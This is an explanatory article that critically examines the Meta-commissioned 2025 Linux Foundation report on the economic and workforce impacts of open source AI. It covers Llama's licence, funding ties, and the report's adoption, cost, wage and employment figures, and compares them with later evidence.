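# "The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI" (2025), the Linux Foundation report commissioned by Meta

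## What is the report, and what was Meta's part in it?

*The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI* is a 38-page review of existing research on how widely companies use open source AI, how much money it saves them, and how AI affects jobs and wages. Anna Hermansen and Cailean Osborne wrote it for Linux Foundation Research, which published it on 21 May 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama family of AI models, commissioned the report, and this is stated on the cover.

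The Linux Foundation is a US nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, including the core of the Linux operating system. Its paying members are mostly companies. Its *Membership Agreement* (2020) lists its purposes as "supporting, promoting, protecting, and standardizing Linux and open source software and technologies". As the report's publisher, the foundation therefore had its own reason to welcome a finding favourable to open source, regardless of who paid for the work.

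Hermansen and Osborne drew on academic papers and consultants' reports, reused results from the foundation's earlier surveys, and added short comments from experts. They ran no new survey or experiment. The best-known figures come from a web survey of 316 professionals that the foundation carried out in August and September 2024. Readers of Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) could easily miss this, though it isn't hidden, because the piece refers to "a new study" and "organizations surveyed".

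In its online catalogue, the Linux Foundation calls the report a "comprehensive analysis of academic and industry literature". This is hard to check because Hermansen and Osborne state no search method or inclusion criteria. Systematic reviews, which are common in medicine, list the databases and search terms used and the rules for including studies, so that another team can repeat the search. Hermansen has done systematic reviews on health data, according to her biography in the same catalogue. Because this report lacks those details, a reader who notices that unfavourable studies are scarce can't tell whether few exist, or whether Hermansen and Osborne overlooked them or left them out. Industry white papers often don't state their search method or inclusion criteria, and this is no sign of bad faith.

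### Open source, open weights and Llama

Open source software is code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The usual test is the Open Source Definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a US nonprofit. Among other things, a licence must not discriminate against any person or group (point 5) or restrict use in any field of activity (point 6).

AI models complicate this because their behaviour comes mostly from their parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training on a large body of data. A developer can publish the weights but keep back the training data and training code. Other people can then run and adapt the model without being able to see how it was made. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever the licence allows them to do next. Open source AI is a narrower term for AI that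 anyone may use, study, change and share, and people disagree about which components a developer must release for a model to qualify.

Hermansen and Osborne cover only generative models under permissive licences. Jackson explained in *Open Source AI* (TechRepublic, 2025) that their definition comes from the Model Openness Framework of the Generative AI Commons, a group within the Linux Foundation's AI community. It requires the model's architecture, parameters and documentation to be released under licences that allow use, modification and distribution. The Open Source Initiative's AI definition of October 2024 is stricter. It also requires source code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, though the data may stay private.

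So the two definitions differ on components. On the licence they are much closer, and the licence is where Llama runs into trouble.

Llama 4 was the current version when the report came out. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release must request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. A start-up that passes that number later does not need one. The rule therefore affects only a handful of very large firms, several of which compete with Meta. The licence for the earlier Llama 3.2 has the same threshold.

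All other users must follow an acceptable use policy, and the policy for Llama 4 contains a second exclusion. Meta withholds the rights to any multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the European Union and from companies with their principal place of business there. People who use a finished product that contains such a model are exempt. The two models that Meta released as Llama 4 in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, are both multimodal, so the exclusion applies to both for developers based in the EU.

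These terms fail the Open Source Definition on a plain reading. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, said the same about the previous generation in February 2025. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* lists failures on points 5 and 6 and on the freedom to use the model for any purpose, and adds that the newer and more controversial AI definition isn't needed to reach that conclusion.

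Llama 4 also falls outside the report's own definition, unless "permissive" means little more than free of charge for most people outside Europe. Programmers normally use the word for licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone do almost anything provided they keep a notice, and Llama's licence is more restrictive. A defender of Meta could argue for a looser reading because nearly every small business is free to use, modify and pass on the models, and small businesses matter most for claims about economic benefit. That argument has some force against the 700-million-user clause but none against the European exclusion, which applies to a two-person firm in Lyon as much as to a multinational.

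Amanda Brock, the chief executive of OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology, made the complaint publicly within days. "Llama isn't 'open source', whatever definition you chose to use," she said in ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*, adding that neither Meta nor the study acknowledged this. Critics use "open washing" to mean calling a product open source when its licence doesn't qualify or components are missing. Brock called Llama a step in the right direction, but she worried that using the term "open source" loosely has legal consequences, because EU regulators now use it to decide who gets exemptions from AI rules.

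Her main evidence was a line in Meta's announcement saying that the foundation's research "shows how open source AI models, like Llama, are driving economic growth". The charge against Meta is well supported. The charge against the foundation, which did not write that line, is that it failed to tell readers that Meta's flagship product does not fit the definition of open source, even though Meta's use of the term was already in dispute when the foundation took the commission. That seems fair, and a footnote would have been enough to fix it.

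ITPro printed no reply from Meta or the foundation. The closest thing to one is an interview Hermansen gave to a technology news site, though she was not responding to Brock. According to the summary in TFiR's *How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Economics, Talent, and Innovation*, she said that definitions of open source AI are still forming and that work is under way to align several frameworks. Her point addresses the argument over components, which is unsettled, but not the objection to Llama's licence, which rests on decades-old rules for software.

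### The commission

Meta joined the Linux Foundation in August 2020 at the highest membership level, Platinum, and Kathy Kam, then its head of open source, got a seat on the foundation's board (Linux Foundation, 2020). The Platinum fee was $500,000 a year under that summer's membership agreement. Meta still had a director on the board, Ben Maurer, according to the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

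It would be a stretch to call the foundation dependent on Meta. The annual report forecasts revenue of about $311 million for 2025, so a fee of $500,000 would be roughly 0.16 percent of it. Maurer is one of 23 people on the board list, and the others include employees of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which sell closed models. But Meta's support goes beyond the fee. The company also employs engineers who work on foundation projects, and it pays separately to join some of the smaller foundations within the Linux Foundation. The eBPF Foundation (2026), which supports a technology for extending the Linux kernel, announced Meta as a Platinum member in July 2026. The annual report breaks revenue down by type and not by company, so the total from Meta is not public.

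Commissioned work is also routine for the research arm, which Hilary Carter joined the foundation to launch in 2021. Amazon has commissioned a survey about its OpenSearch software, Intel has sponsored one of open source developers, and the foundation prepared a study of energy systems for a department of the Canadian government. The Linux Foundation's *LF Research Sponsorship Prospectus* (2024), dated seven months before the Meta report, promises to "establish independent facts" and describes the finished reports as "high-value marketing collateral". It includes the question "What is the hypothesis to be tested, or headlines desired from research?" for prospective clients.

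The Linux Foundation has kept that question in its *LF Research 2027 Prospectus*, which gives the Meta report as an example of research that companies fund. A university ethics board would not be happy with the wording. But the question does not prove that anyone wrote a headline first and found the evidence afterwards, since a client may want a headline and not get it.

Neither Meta nor the foundation has published the fee. The foundation's 2024 price list gives about $25,000 to $96,000 for surveys and a similar range for interview studies, but doesn't include literature reviews. The 2027 list gives $25,000 to $100,000 for a "bespoke" study and $100,000 to $200,000 for a large one with several datasets. A desk review by two authors would presumably fall in the lower range, but that is a guess.

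The contract is not public either. The most important unknown is whether it allowed Meta to read, comment on or block the text before publication. In its 2024 prospectus, the foundation offers a pre-publication review to companies that pay $15,000 towards one of its own studies. The prospectus does not list what a company gets for commissioning a whole study. A client that pays more would presumably get at least as much, but no public document confirms this. In the 2027 edition, comparable sponsors see the questionnaire and get an early view of the findings, but a review of the report itself is no longer listed.

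The report was the first of six in what the Linux Foundation's catalogue now calls a "Meta-sponsored series." The second covers Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. The third, *The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies* (Hermansen and Sandberg, 2025), reviews the evidence for the Pacific Rim countries in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The fourth covers Latin America. The Linux Foundation (2026) published the fifth, on Canada, in February 2026. The sixth, on India, followed, and like the Canadian report it presents open source AI as an economic opportunity for the country.

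The later reports in the series are relevant to reading the first. They were aimed at governments and timed for them. The foundation published the APEC study alongside the leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, and called it "a call to action" in *Open Source AI Is Powering a More Inclusive Digital Economy across APEC*. The India report came out ahead of that country's AI summit. The subject also shifts toward AI in general. Three of the six titles, those on Africa and the Middle East, Latin America and India, refer to the value or impact of "AI" without "open source". There is far more evidence about AI in general than about open source AI, and the temptation to use the former in place of the latter is present from the first report.

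### The experts

The authors quote several experts, most prominently the economist Frank Nagle, whom they present as a Harvard academic. This was accurate but incomplete, because on 20 May 2025, the day before the report appeared, the Linux Foundation (2025) announced that it had made Nagle its advising chief economist. In the announcement he described his aim as "expanding the open source market position through partnerships, research and advocacy", particularly in open source AI. The authors had probably finished the text before then, but the foundation must have known that it was about to appoint him.

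Nagle co-directed a joint initiative of Harvard Business School and the Linux Foundation from 2018 to 2025. His curriculum vitae (Nagle, 2025) lists four grants from the foundation, all held with his Harvard colleague Karim Lakhani: $500,000 in 2018, $509,000 in 2020, $500,000 in 2022 and $150,000 in 2024, or about $1.66 million in total. Nagle and Hermansen, one of the report's authors, also co-wrote a 2024 study of how companies fund open source software, with eight others.

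The report also reviews Nagle's own research. Its widely quoted estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist comes from a working paper he wrote with Manuel Hoffmann and Yanuo Zhou. Two weeks after the report was published, Nagle (2025) summarised it on the foundation's website in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, citing four of his own studies. He said at the start that Meta had commissioned the project, and the author note gives his position at the foundation and mentions its grants. Readers of the summary can therefore take these ties into account when judging his enthusiasm, but readers of the report, which gives only his Harvard affiliation, are likely to take him for an outsider.

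These ties don't make Nagle's findings wrong, but they do reduce the number of independent sources in the report. The overlap is greatest for PyTorch, a library of code that developers use to build and train AI models. Meta created PyTorch and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, which set up a PyTorch Foundation to run it. Matt White, another of the experts in the report, headed the PyTorch Foundation. Nagle, the Linux Foundation's economist, and Daniel Yue studied what happened after the transfer. They found that Meta's own contributions fell, those from outside companies such as chip makers rose, and those from PyTorch's users stayed about the same. Hermansen and Osborne use this result as a case study in the report.

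The donation changed who controlled PyTorch, which had already been open source for years. Jackson took the study to show what happens when a company makes a model open source, but PyTorch is not a model. If the study's lesson applies to AI models at all, it is that outsiders contribute more once the original owner gives up control, and Meta has not given up control of Llama.

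## Do the adoption and cost figures show what the report says?

PyTorch also matters for the report's best-known figure, that 89 percent of AI-using organisations use open source AI in some form. The figure comes from 255 answers to a question in the 2024 survey about how much of the code infrastructure supporting generative AI is open source. It appears to count everyone who gave an answer above "none".

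Code infrastructure is a broad term that can include PyTorch and similar libraries. A company that does all its AI work with a closed model from OpenAI, but has one data scientist who uses PyTorch, could truthfully say that some of its infrastructure is open. It would then count as a user of open source AI without ever having downloaded an open model. A later paper, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), lists open source tools at every stage of the work, from training a model to running it and building applications on top. Given how common these tools are, it is surprising that 11 percent said they used none, though some of them probably didn't know what their software was built on.

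Hermansen and Osborne had a better figure available. A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, Mozilla and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation found that 63 percent of organisations used open source AI models. Using a model is much closer to what most people mean by adoption, and the figure is 26 points lower. The two surveys reached different people, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap. Even in the 63 percent figure, a company that tried an open model on one small project counts the same as a company that runs everything on one.

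### Who answered the 2024 survey

The Linux Foundation's *2024 Generative AI Survey* (2024) was a ten-minute web questionnaire in English, Chinese and Japanese. It targeted "Professionals familiar with the use of generative AI in their organizations" and screened respondents for eligibility, so people at companies that had not used generative AI were unlikely to take part. The 89 percent figure therefore can't be applied to companies in general, although the restriction is reasonable for a survey about how companies use the technology. Meta's announcement does limit the figure to organisations that use AI.

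A bigger concern is that everyone who qualified and finished the survey got a 30 percent discount on a Linux Foundation online training course. This appeals most to people who already want such training, and they are more likely than the average manager to work with open source software and to think well of it. The size of the effect on the results is unknown.

A random sample of 255 people would give the 89 percent figure a margin of error of about four points either way. These respondents weren't a random sample, and that margin doesn't cover the effect of who chose to respond. The foundation promised to publish the dataset, so outsiders could at least recalculate the results.

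The same question applies to Meta's claim that "Smaller businesses are adopting open source AI at a higher rate than larger ones." The finding is that a larger share of generative AI infrastructure was open at smaller companies. A rate of adoption would be the share of companies that use open source AI at all. The two measures can easily differ. Suppose a five-person firm runs one chatbot, entirely on open code, while a bank runs twenty open models and much more proprietary software. The small firm has the higher open share even though the bank uses far more open source AI.

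Some evidence suggests that large companies are in the bank's position. In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, a survey of 1,491 people in July 2024, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue were using generative AI in more parts of their organisations than smaller companies were. It is still quite plausible that small firms rely more on open source, because they have less money and fewer existing contracts with software vendors. But splitting 255 answers by company size leaves small groups, each with a margin of error much wider than four points.

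### What respondents believed about cost

Two of the report's cost figures also come from the 2024 survey. In it, 66 percent of respondents agreed with a statement that open source AI costs less than proprietary AI, and in a separate question, 46 percent gave cost as a reason for choosing open source. Meta's announcement mistakenly treats the 46 percent as a share of the 66 percent, calling them "nearly half of those organizations." That would mean only about 30 percent of all respondents gave cost as a reason, so the mistake understates the support for Meta's case.

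Neither question was about actual spending. This matters more for AI than for most software because an open model is free to download but expensive to run. Running one takes chips, rented or bought, and people who know how to keep the system working. With a closed model, the vendor's fee covers the chips and much of the upkeep. A rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so a company that makes little use of a model it runs itself can pay more than a vendor would have charged. Which option is cheaper therefore depends on how much a company uses AI, and a general statement about cost leaves this out.

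The survey targeted people familiar with how their organisation uses generative AI, who don't necessarily know what it pays. Some respondents presumably had real bills in mind when they agreed that open source costs less, but others may have meant only that there is no licence fee. The two figures are therefore weak evidence of savings, though they are useful evidence of why companies are drawn to open source AI, and 46 percent is a respectable share for a single reason.

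### Where "3.5 times" comes from

The 3.5 multiplier is for all open source software. It comes from Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's working paper *The Value of Open Source Software*, which uses spending figures for 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and includes no estimate for AI models.

The three economists wanted to estimate the value of open source code, which has no price. They used two datasets, which the technology news site The Decoder describes in its summary of the paper. One records the open source code that companies build into their products, and the other identifies the open source code that visitors encounter on companies' websites. The economists estimated that hiring programmers to rewrite every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion. If each company using a package had to rewrite it for itself, they estimated the cost would be $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000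 times as much, because so many companies use the same code.

The multiplier follows from adding this to what the world already spent on software in 2020, about $3.4 trillion:

(3.4 + 8.8) ÷ 3.4 ≈ 3.6

With these rounded inputs, the result is slightly above the published 3.5. It means that companies would spend about three and a half times *as much* as they do now. In the abstract, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the economists wrote "3.5 times more", which is common but loose wording because the increase is about 2.6 times current spending.

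Nearly all of the result comes from the assumption that every company would build its own copy. Open Path's *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software* rejects the headline figure of $8.8 trillion for this reason. If open source did not exist, vendors would write many of the missing packages once and sell them to thousands of customers. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou state their assumption openly, describing a world in which the software "has to be recreated at each firm". Their figure makes sense as a measure of the repeated work that open source avoids, but it is much less convincing as a forecast of what companies would spend without open source.

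By the paper's own numbers, if somebody rewrote all the software once and shared it at cost, the extra $4.15 billion would raise world software spending by about 0.1 percent. Vendors would charge more than cost, possibly much more where they had no competitors. So the true multiplier is between 1.001 and 3.6, and the paper's method can't narrow that range.

The assumption is even harder to accept for AI models. A company that lost access to open models would buy access to a closed one, as most companies already do, rather than train its own, which costs a great deal for a leading model. The saving from open models is therefore the difference in price between using closed and open models, and economists can observe both prices.

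### The 50 percent that McKinsey did not find

The report's other large cost figure is wrong because Hermansen and Osborne mistook the share of survey respondents who reported a saving for the size of the saving. They refer to "AI's 50%+ reduction in business unit costs", and the source is a chart in McKinsey's *The state of AI*. McKinsey had asked respondents whether generative AI had changed costs in the business units that used it, and in six functions, between 51 and 61 percent reported a decrease of any size.

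McKinsey also published the size of the decreases. The table shows the figures for the second half of 2024, as percentages of respondents whose organisations used generative AI in each function. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Business function | Any cost decrease | By 20% or more | By 11–19% | By 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain and inventory | 61 | 7 | 15 | 39 |
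| Service operations | 58 | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| Strategy and corporate finance | 56 | 15 | 6 | 35 |
| Human resources | 56 | 10 | 14 | 32 |
| Software engineering | 52 | 13 | 16 | 23 |
| Risk, legal and compliance | 51 | 13 | 9 | 29 |
| Marketing and sales | 47 | 10 | 11 | 26 |
| IT | 43 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| Product or service development | 43 | 19 | 7 | 17 |
| Knowledge management | 43 | 19 | 8 | 16 |

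The 61 percent figure comes from supply chain management, where most respondents who reported savings put them at 10 percent or less. The chart's top band starts at 20 percent and has no upper limit, so it cannot show whether any company halved its costs.

If we guess that savings were 5 percent in the lowest band, 15 percent in the middle one and 25 percent in the top one, and count everyone else as having saved nothing, the rough average saving is between 5 and 7 percent in all ten functions. Even with a guess of 40 percent for the top band, the average stays below 10 percent in every function. These averages are, if anything, too high, because some of the people counted as having saved nothing reported that costs had gone up.

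The chart's heading includes "% of respondents", but a hurried reader could easily miss this because the heading also includes "cost decrease" and the bars end in numbers like 61. The article around the chart should also have raised doubts. More than 80 percent of McKinsey's respondents saw no tangible effect of generative AI on their whole organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), and a company that had halved the cost of its supply chain or service department would probably have seen one. However, 17 percent attributed at least 5 percent of their organisation's EBIT to generative AI.

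Hermansen and Osborne combine the supposed halving with the 3.5 multiplier to argue that open source AI saves companies money. Even if both numbers were right, they couldn't be combined this way, because they don't apply to the same quantity. McKinsey asked how using generative AI, compared with not using it, affected a department's total costs, including salaries. The chart doesn't separate open models from closed ones, so any saving in it could come from either. The multiplier applies to software budgets in a hypothetical world without open source.

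Suppose a department costs $1 million a year to run and spends $20,000 of that on a closed AI model. The model may save a lot of staff time, but an open model of the same quality would save just as much. Switching would therefore save at most $20,000, or 2 percent of the department's costs, and only if the open model cost nothing to run. Open models could contribute more where a company couldn't otherwise afford AI, or where it needs to adapt a model in ways a closed vendor doesn't allow. The McKinsey figures provide no evidence about either case.

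### What open models cost, and how much people use them

Six months after the report came out, Nagle and Yue published direct evidence on AI models. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models and pay per request. The data record what people did and what they paid, which none of the report's headline figures do. Nagle and Yue count any model with downloadable weights as open, including Llama, so their definition is looser than the report's.

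From May to September 2025, open models handled about 21 percent of the tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a word) on OpenRouter but brought in about 4 percent of the revenue, because they cost on average about a sixth as much as closed models. In the week of 14 September, the open models from the ten largest developers brought in $142,000, while the closed ones brought in $4.2 million, of which Anthropic accounted for $2.7 million.

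The 21 percent and the report's 89 percent can both be right, because nearly all organisations that use AI may have something open in their systems and still use closed models for most of their work. But open models were far from dominant in 2025, at least in the part of the market that OpenRouter covers, and a reader could wrongly infer from the 89 percent that they were dominant.

Good evidence supports the survey respondents who thought open source was cheaper. MIT Sloan, in its account of Nagle and Yue's work, reports that open models cost 87 percent less to run than closed ones; the November draft gives 84 percent. This comparison could mislead if the open models were worse. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) address that by comparing models of the same measured intelligence, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service,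 and find open models 90 percent cheaper.

Competition explains much of the gap. Anyone with enough computing power can host an open model and sell access to it. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, on OpenRouter, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open models were also close in quality, averaging about 90 percent of closed models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The time they took to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

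Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks than the closed model a customer had used. They calculated what customers would have saved by switching, then scaled the result up from OpenRouter to the whole market, which gave $24.8 billion for 2025. This is the figure that supporters of open models are most likely to quote, but it describes money that customers did not save, and it assumes that they would have lost nothing by switching. Nagle and Yue say that customers may have had good reasons to keep paying six times as much for closed models, such as the cost of changing systems, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models. Benchmark scores also don't measure how often a model will fail at a company's particular task.

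Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, estimating that users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for closed ones that year. This is the closest available measure of what open models save their users in practice, and it is at most a few percent of a market that Nagle and Yue put at $35 billion or more. It leaves out the value of adapting open models to special purposes and of the knowledge that spreads when developers publish them. Nagle and Yue think this wider value could exceed the savings they estimated, but nobody has measured it.

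OpenRouter carried just under 1 percent of the market, and its users chose a service built for switching between models. They are probably more willing than most to try open ones, so the true share for open models could be lower than 21 percent. But the data also leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines, which is why Nagle and Yue call complete measurement of open model use "nearly impossible". They argue that this omission matters less than it seems to, because security-conscious organisations also buy closed models directly from vendors, and the data leaves out that use too. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the two omissions are the same size.

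The share has also risen since. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that in one week around the start of June 2026, open-weight models handled 69.1 percent of the OpenRouter tokens that he could assign to a named open or closed model. One week is hard to compare with a five-month average, and use of open models jumps when developers release new ones. Still, a rise from about a fifth to more than two thirds is too large for one unusual week to explain. Open models' share of revenue would have risen less. If they still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, 69 percent of the tokens would bring in roughly a quarter of the revenue.

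It is unclear how far this holds outside OpenRouter. Lisk (2026) used the platform's weekly data to study how readily developers replace one model with another, and confines the analysis to OpenRouter because it is only one part of the wider market. Switching models takes little effort there, but it is harder for a large company with a yearly contract and software built around one vendor's model, even if the company has seen the same prices.

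## What does the report say about jobs, wages and particular industries, and has it held up?

Hermansen and Osborne expect AI to displace few workers, and they count this among the benefits of open source AI. But nearly all of their evidence on workers is about AI in general, and they themselves list the effect of open models on workers as a gap for future research.

Open models could push employment in either direction, so reasoning alone can't settle their effect. A company that runs its own model needs people to maintain it, which a company renting a closed model mostly doesn't. But cheap models also make it worthwhile to automate more work, so open models may speed up whatever effect AI has on jobs. Even if all the workforce findings were right, they wouldn't show whether open source AI is good or bad for workers.

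### Hiring managers and job cuts

The report's most reassuring figure is that 95 percent of hiring managers do not plan to cut staff because of AI. In the body of the report, however, Hermansen and Osborne write that AI had reduced headcount for 5 percent of respondents in 2023 and 2024. The 95 percent figure seems to come from subtracting that 5 percent from 100, but the 5 percent covers only past cuts, and managers who have made none may still be planning some.

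This is partly excusable because the figure comes from the Linux Foundation's 2024 State of Tech Talent report. The survey was published during 2024, so any answer about that year must have been partly a forecast.

The respondents were 418 people who hire or recruit IT professionals, according to TechRepublic's *Only 29% of Companies Laid Off IT Staff in 2023* (2024). In the same survey, 29 percent of organisations had reduced their technical headcount in 2023 for any reason, so these managers attributed most of the cuts to causes other than AI. Their answers are about technical staff and provide little evidence about call-centre workers or translators, whose jobs AI may threaten more. Tech Newsday's *Open Source AI Adoption Surges With Cost Savings* repeated the figure without these limits, reporting that 5 percent of hiring managers had cut headcount because of AI "in the past year".

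In the Linux Foundation's 2024 survey, the source of the 89 percent adoption figure, 14 percent of organisations had cut staff because of generative AI, as had 17 percent of heavy adopters. Another 19 percent of organisations had hired because of it. Hermansen and Osborne rely on this survey for adoption and cost but leave out the staffing results.

The 5 percent and 14 percent figures can both be right. The 14 percent comes from the 2024 survey, which targeted organisations that use generative AI, and a company that doesn't use it can hardly cut staff because of it. But AI users are the right group for a report on what open source AI does for the companies that adopt it, and cuts were almost three times as common among them.

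The omission is odd because the result isn't especially bad for the report's argument, as more organisations had hired than had cut. The five-point difference is within the margin of error for a random sample of 316 people, so the safest reading is that hiring and cutting were about equally common. That is less striking than the 95 percent figure, and the survey doesn't record how many jobs were added or cut.

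### What AI skills pay

Hermansen and Osborne also report that people with AI skills earn 21 percent more on average according to one source, and up to 25 percent more according to another. Both figures are real, but neither measures how much a course in AI would add to a worker's pay.

The 21 percent comes from Stephany and Teutloff (2022), in *What is the Price of a Skill?*, who studied 49,884 projects that US freelancers completed through a large online platform between 2014 and 2022. For each of 962 skills, they estimated an equation of this form:

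log(hourly wage) = β₀ + β₁·year + β₂·occupation + β₃·experience + β₄·skill + error

The skill term is 1 if the project required that skill and 0 if it didn't. Stephany and Teutloff interpret β₄ as the percentage difference in pay between projects that did and didn't require the skill, when the year, the type of work and the freelancer's number of past projects are the same. The average difference across all 962 skills was 8 percent, so 8 percent is a better baseline than zero for judging the 21 percent for AI skills.

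The premium also varied widely around the average. It was 40 percent for machine learning and 27 percent for deep learning, but 8 percent for Python, the main programming language for AI, and 5 percent for Java. These are skills for building AI systems, while most people would now take "AI skills" to mean using a chatbot. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they don't measure what an office worker gains from learning to use one.

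A premium like this can arise without the skill itself raising anyone's pay. Stephany and Teutloff had no data on the freelancers' education, and someone who takes on deep-learning work may well have a doctorate in statistics and would earn more anyway. They also estimated the premium for each skill separately. A project that requires machine learning usually requires other well-paid skills too, so the machine-learning premium includes part of the value of those skills.

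Stephany and Teutloff's main finding is that the value of a skill depends on what else a worker can do, which also makes it hard to apply a single figure to everyone. Software and technology skills were seven times as valuable to marketing workers as to people already working in technology. Skills that many workers offered tended to have lower premiums, so a successful large-scale training programme could reduce the premium for the skills it taught.

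Stephany and Teutloff try to avoid causal claims. They call the statement "acquiring deep-learning skills will increase my wage by 27%" problematic, and consider their numbers useful for ranking skills against each other. But their own abstract describes AI skills as "increasing worker wages by 21% on average", so Hermansen and Osborne are only partly to blame for repeating the causal claim.

The second figure is from PwC's *2024 AI Jobs Barometer* (2024), an analysis of job advertisements by the accounting and consulting firm. PwC compared the pay in advertisements that asked for specialist AI skills with the pay in other advertisements for the same occupation. It had enough data to do so in five countries:

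| Country | Average premium in 2023 |
|---|---|
| United States | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 14% |
| Canada | 11% |
| Singapore | 7% |
| Australia | 6% |

"Up to 25 percent" therefore means 25 percent in the United States and much less in the other four countries. For lawyers in Singapore, the difference was minus 5 percent. PwC states that the findings do not show cause and effect. Employers who ask for AI specialists may be richer firms that pay everyone more, or may be filling more senior posts under the same job title.

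PwC Australia's *AI-fuels fourfold productivity gains with job growth bucking expectations* (2025) gives a global wage premium of 56 percent for 2024, up from 25 percent the year before. The earlier edition gave 25 percent for the United States alone, so the two figures may not be comparable. If the premium did double in a year, that would reflect competition for scarce specialists more than skills a typical worker could learn in that time.

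### Industry projections and a test of diagnosis

Hermansen and Osborne cover five industries, including healthcare, manufacturing and energy. Most of the financial figures in this part of the report are projections that McKinsey made in 2023 for generative AI of any kind. They are estimates of what companies could gain from using the technology widely, made when hardly any company was doing so. A hospital or factory that used only closed models would contribute to these totals just as much as one that used open models.

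Most of what the report adds about open models is argument. Hospitals and manufacturers can run an open model on their own machines, so they don't have to send sensitive data to an outside vendor. Energy companies may avoid open models to protect what they know. These points are plausible, but no one has quantified them.

Healthcare is the only industry for which the report has a direct comparison between an open and a closed model. Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, tested the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 70 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published. The model had to list possible diagnoses without searching the internet. Two physicians scored each list from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning that it contained the right answer.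 Buckley and colleagues then compared the scores with those OpenAI's GPT-4 had received on the same cases in an earlier study.

Llama's list included the correct diagnosis in 49 of the 70 cases (70 percent) and GPT-4's in 45 (64 percent). Llama's first suggestion was right in 29 cases and GPT-4's in 26. Neither difference is large enough to show that Llama was better, and Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that 70 cases are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either model.

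The researchers also tested Llama on 22 cases published after its training data ended, because it might have seen the earlier cases and their answers during training. It did about as well, including the right diagnosis in its list for 16 of them. They didn't test GPT-4 on the newer cases.

This is good evidence that an open-weight model had caught up with a closed one on a hard task, and Hermansen and Osborne were right to include it. But the Llama test took place in August 2024, 17 months after GPT-4 came out, so Llama had caught up with an older model. The task was also easier than a doctor's work in one important way, because each case came as a summary with the relevant facts already gathered. The study has no data on costs, patients or staff, so it can't support the sums of money the report cites alongside it.

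The open model in the comparison was Llama, whose licence the Open Source Initiative rejects. In *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, Chan, Xu and Lv (2025) ran a similar test on 100 cases with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose MIT licence, unlike Llama's, is permissive. They reached much the same conclusion, again by comparing a new open model with old GPT-4 results.

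### Employment since the report came out

The Linux Foundation has remained optimistic about jobs. In June 2025, a month after the Meta report, it published Gerosa and Lawson's *2025 State of Tech Talent* (2025), subtitled "The Not So Disruptive Workforce Impact of AI". The subtitle of the next edition, Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen's *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (2026), begins "Not a jobs crisis, but a skills crisis". The foundation's education arm contributed the foreword to both. It sells training, so it benefits from a skills crisis, but that doesn't by itself make the diagnosis wrong.

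The main evidence for a skills crisis is that organisations say they are short of specialists. Hilary Carter, the foundation's head of research, told TFiR that technical teams are "woefully understaffed" in areas such as AI and cybersecurity. By the foundation's own figures, the shortage has eased, from 68 percent of organisations understaffed in AI and machine learning in 2025 to 47 percent understaffed in AI in 2026. A shortage of specialists doesn't rule out job losses elsewhere. Stephany and Teutloff note that new technology can cause unemployment and labour shortages at once, because the new jobs require different skills from the old ones.

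The other evidence is the net hiring effect, which is probably the share of organisations that expect AI to increase their technical staff minus the share that expect it to reduce them. Gerosa and Lawson put it at 18 percent for 2024, rising to 23 percent in 2026, in a passage that the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted on his blog. The 2026 survey put it at 34 percent worldwide and 27 percent in Europe for that year. Techzine reported this as net growth in IT employment, but growth of 34 percent in one year would be extraordinary.

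If so, the net effect can be positive while total employment falls. Suppose that ninety small firms each hire one person and ten large firms each cut a hundred. The net effect is plus 80 percent, but there are 910 fewer jobs. There is some basis for this worry, because the European edition of the 2026 survey has a net effect of minus 15 percent at the largest organisations, according to Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Report Indicates AI Driving Tech Hiring*.

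Payroll records are better evidence because they count people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering millions of workers up to June 2026, and finds no sign of widespread job displacement across the economy. The Meta report's forecast has held up so far on this central point.

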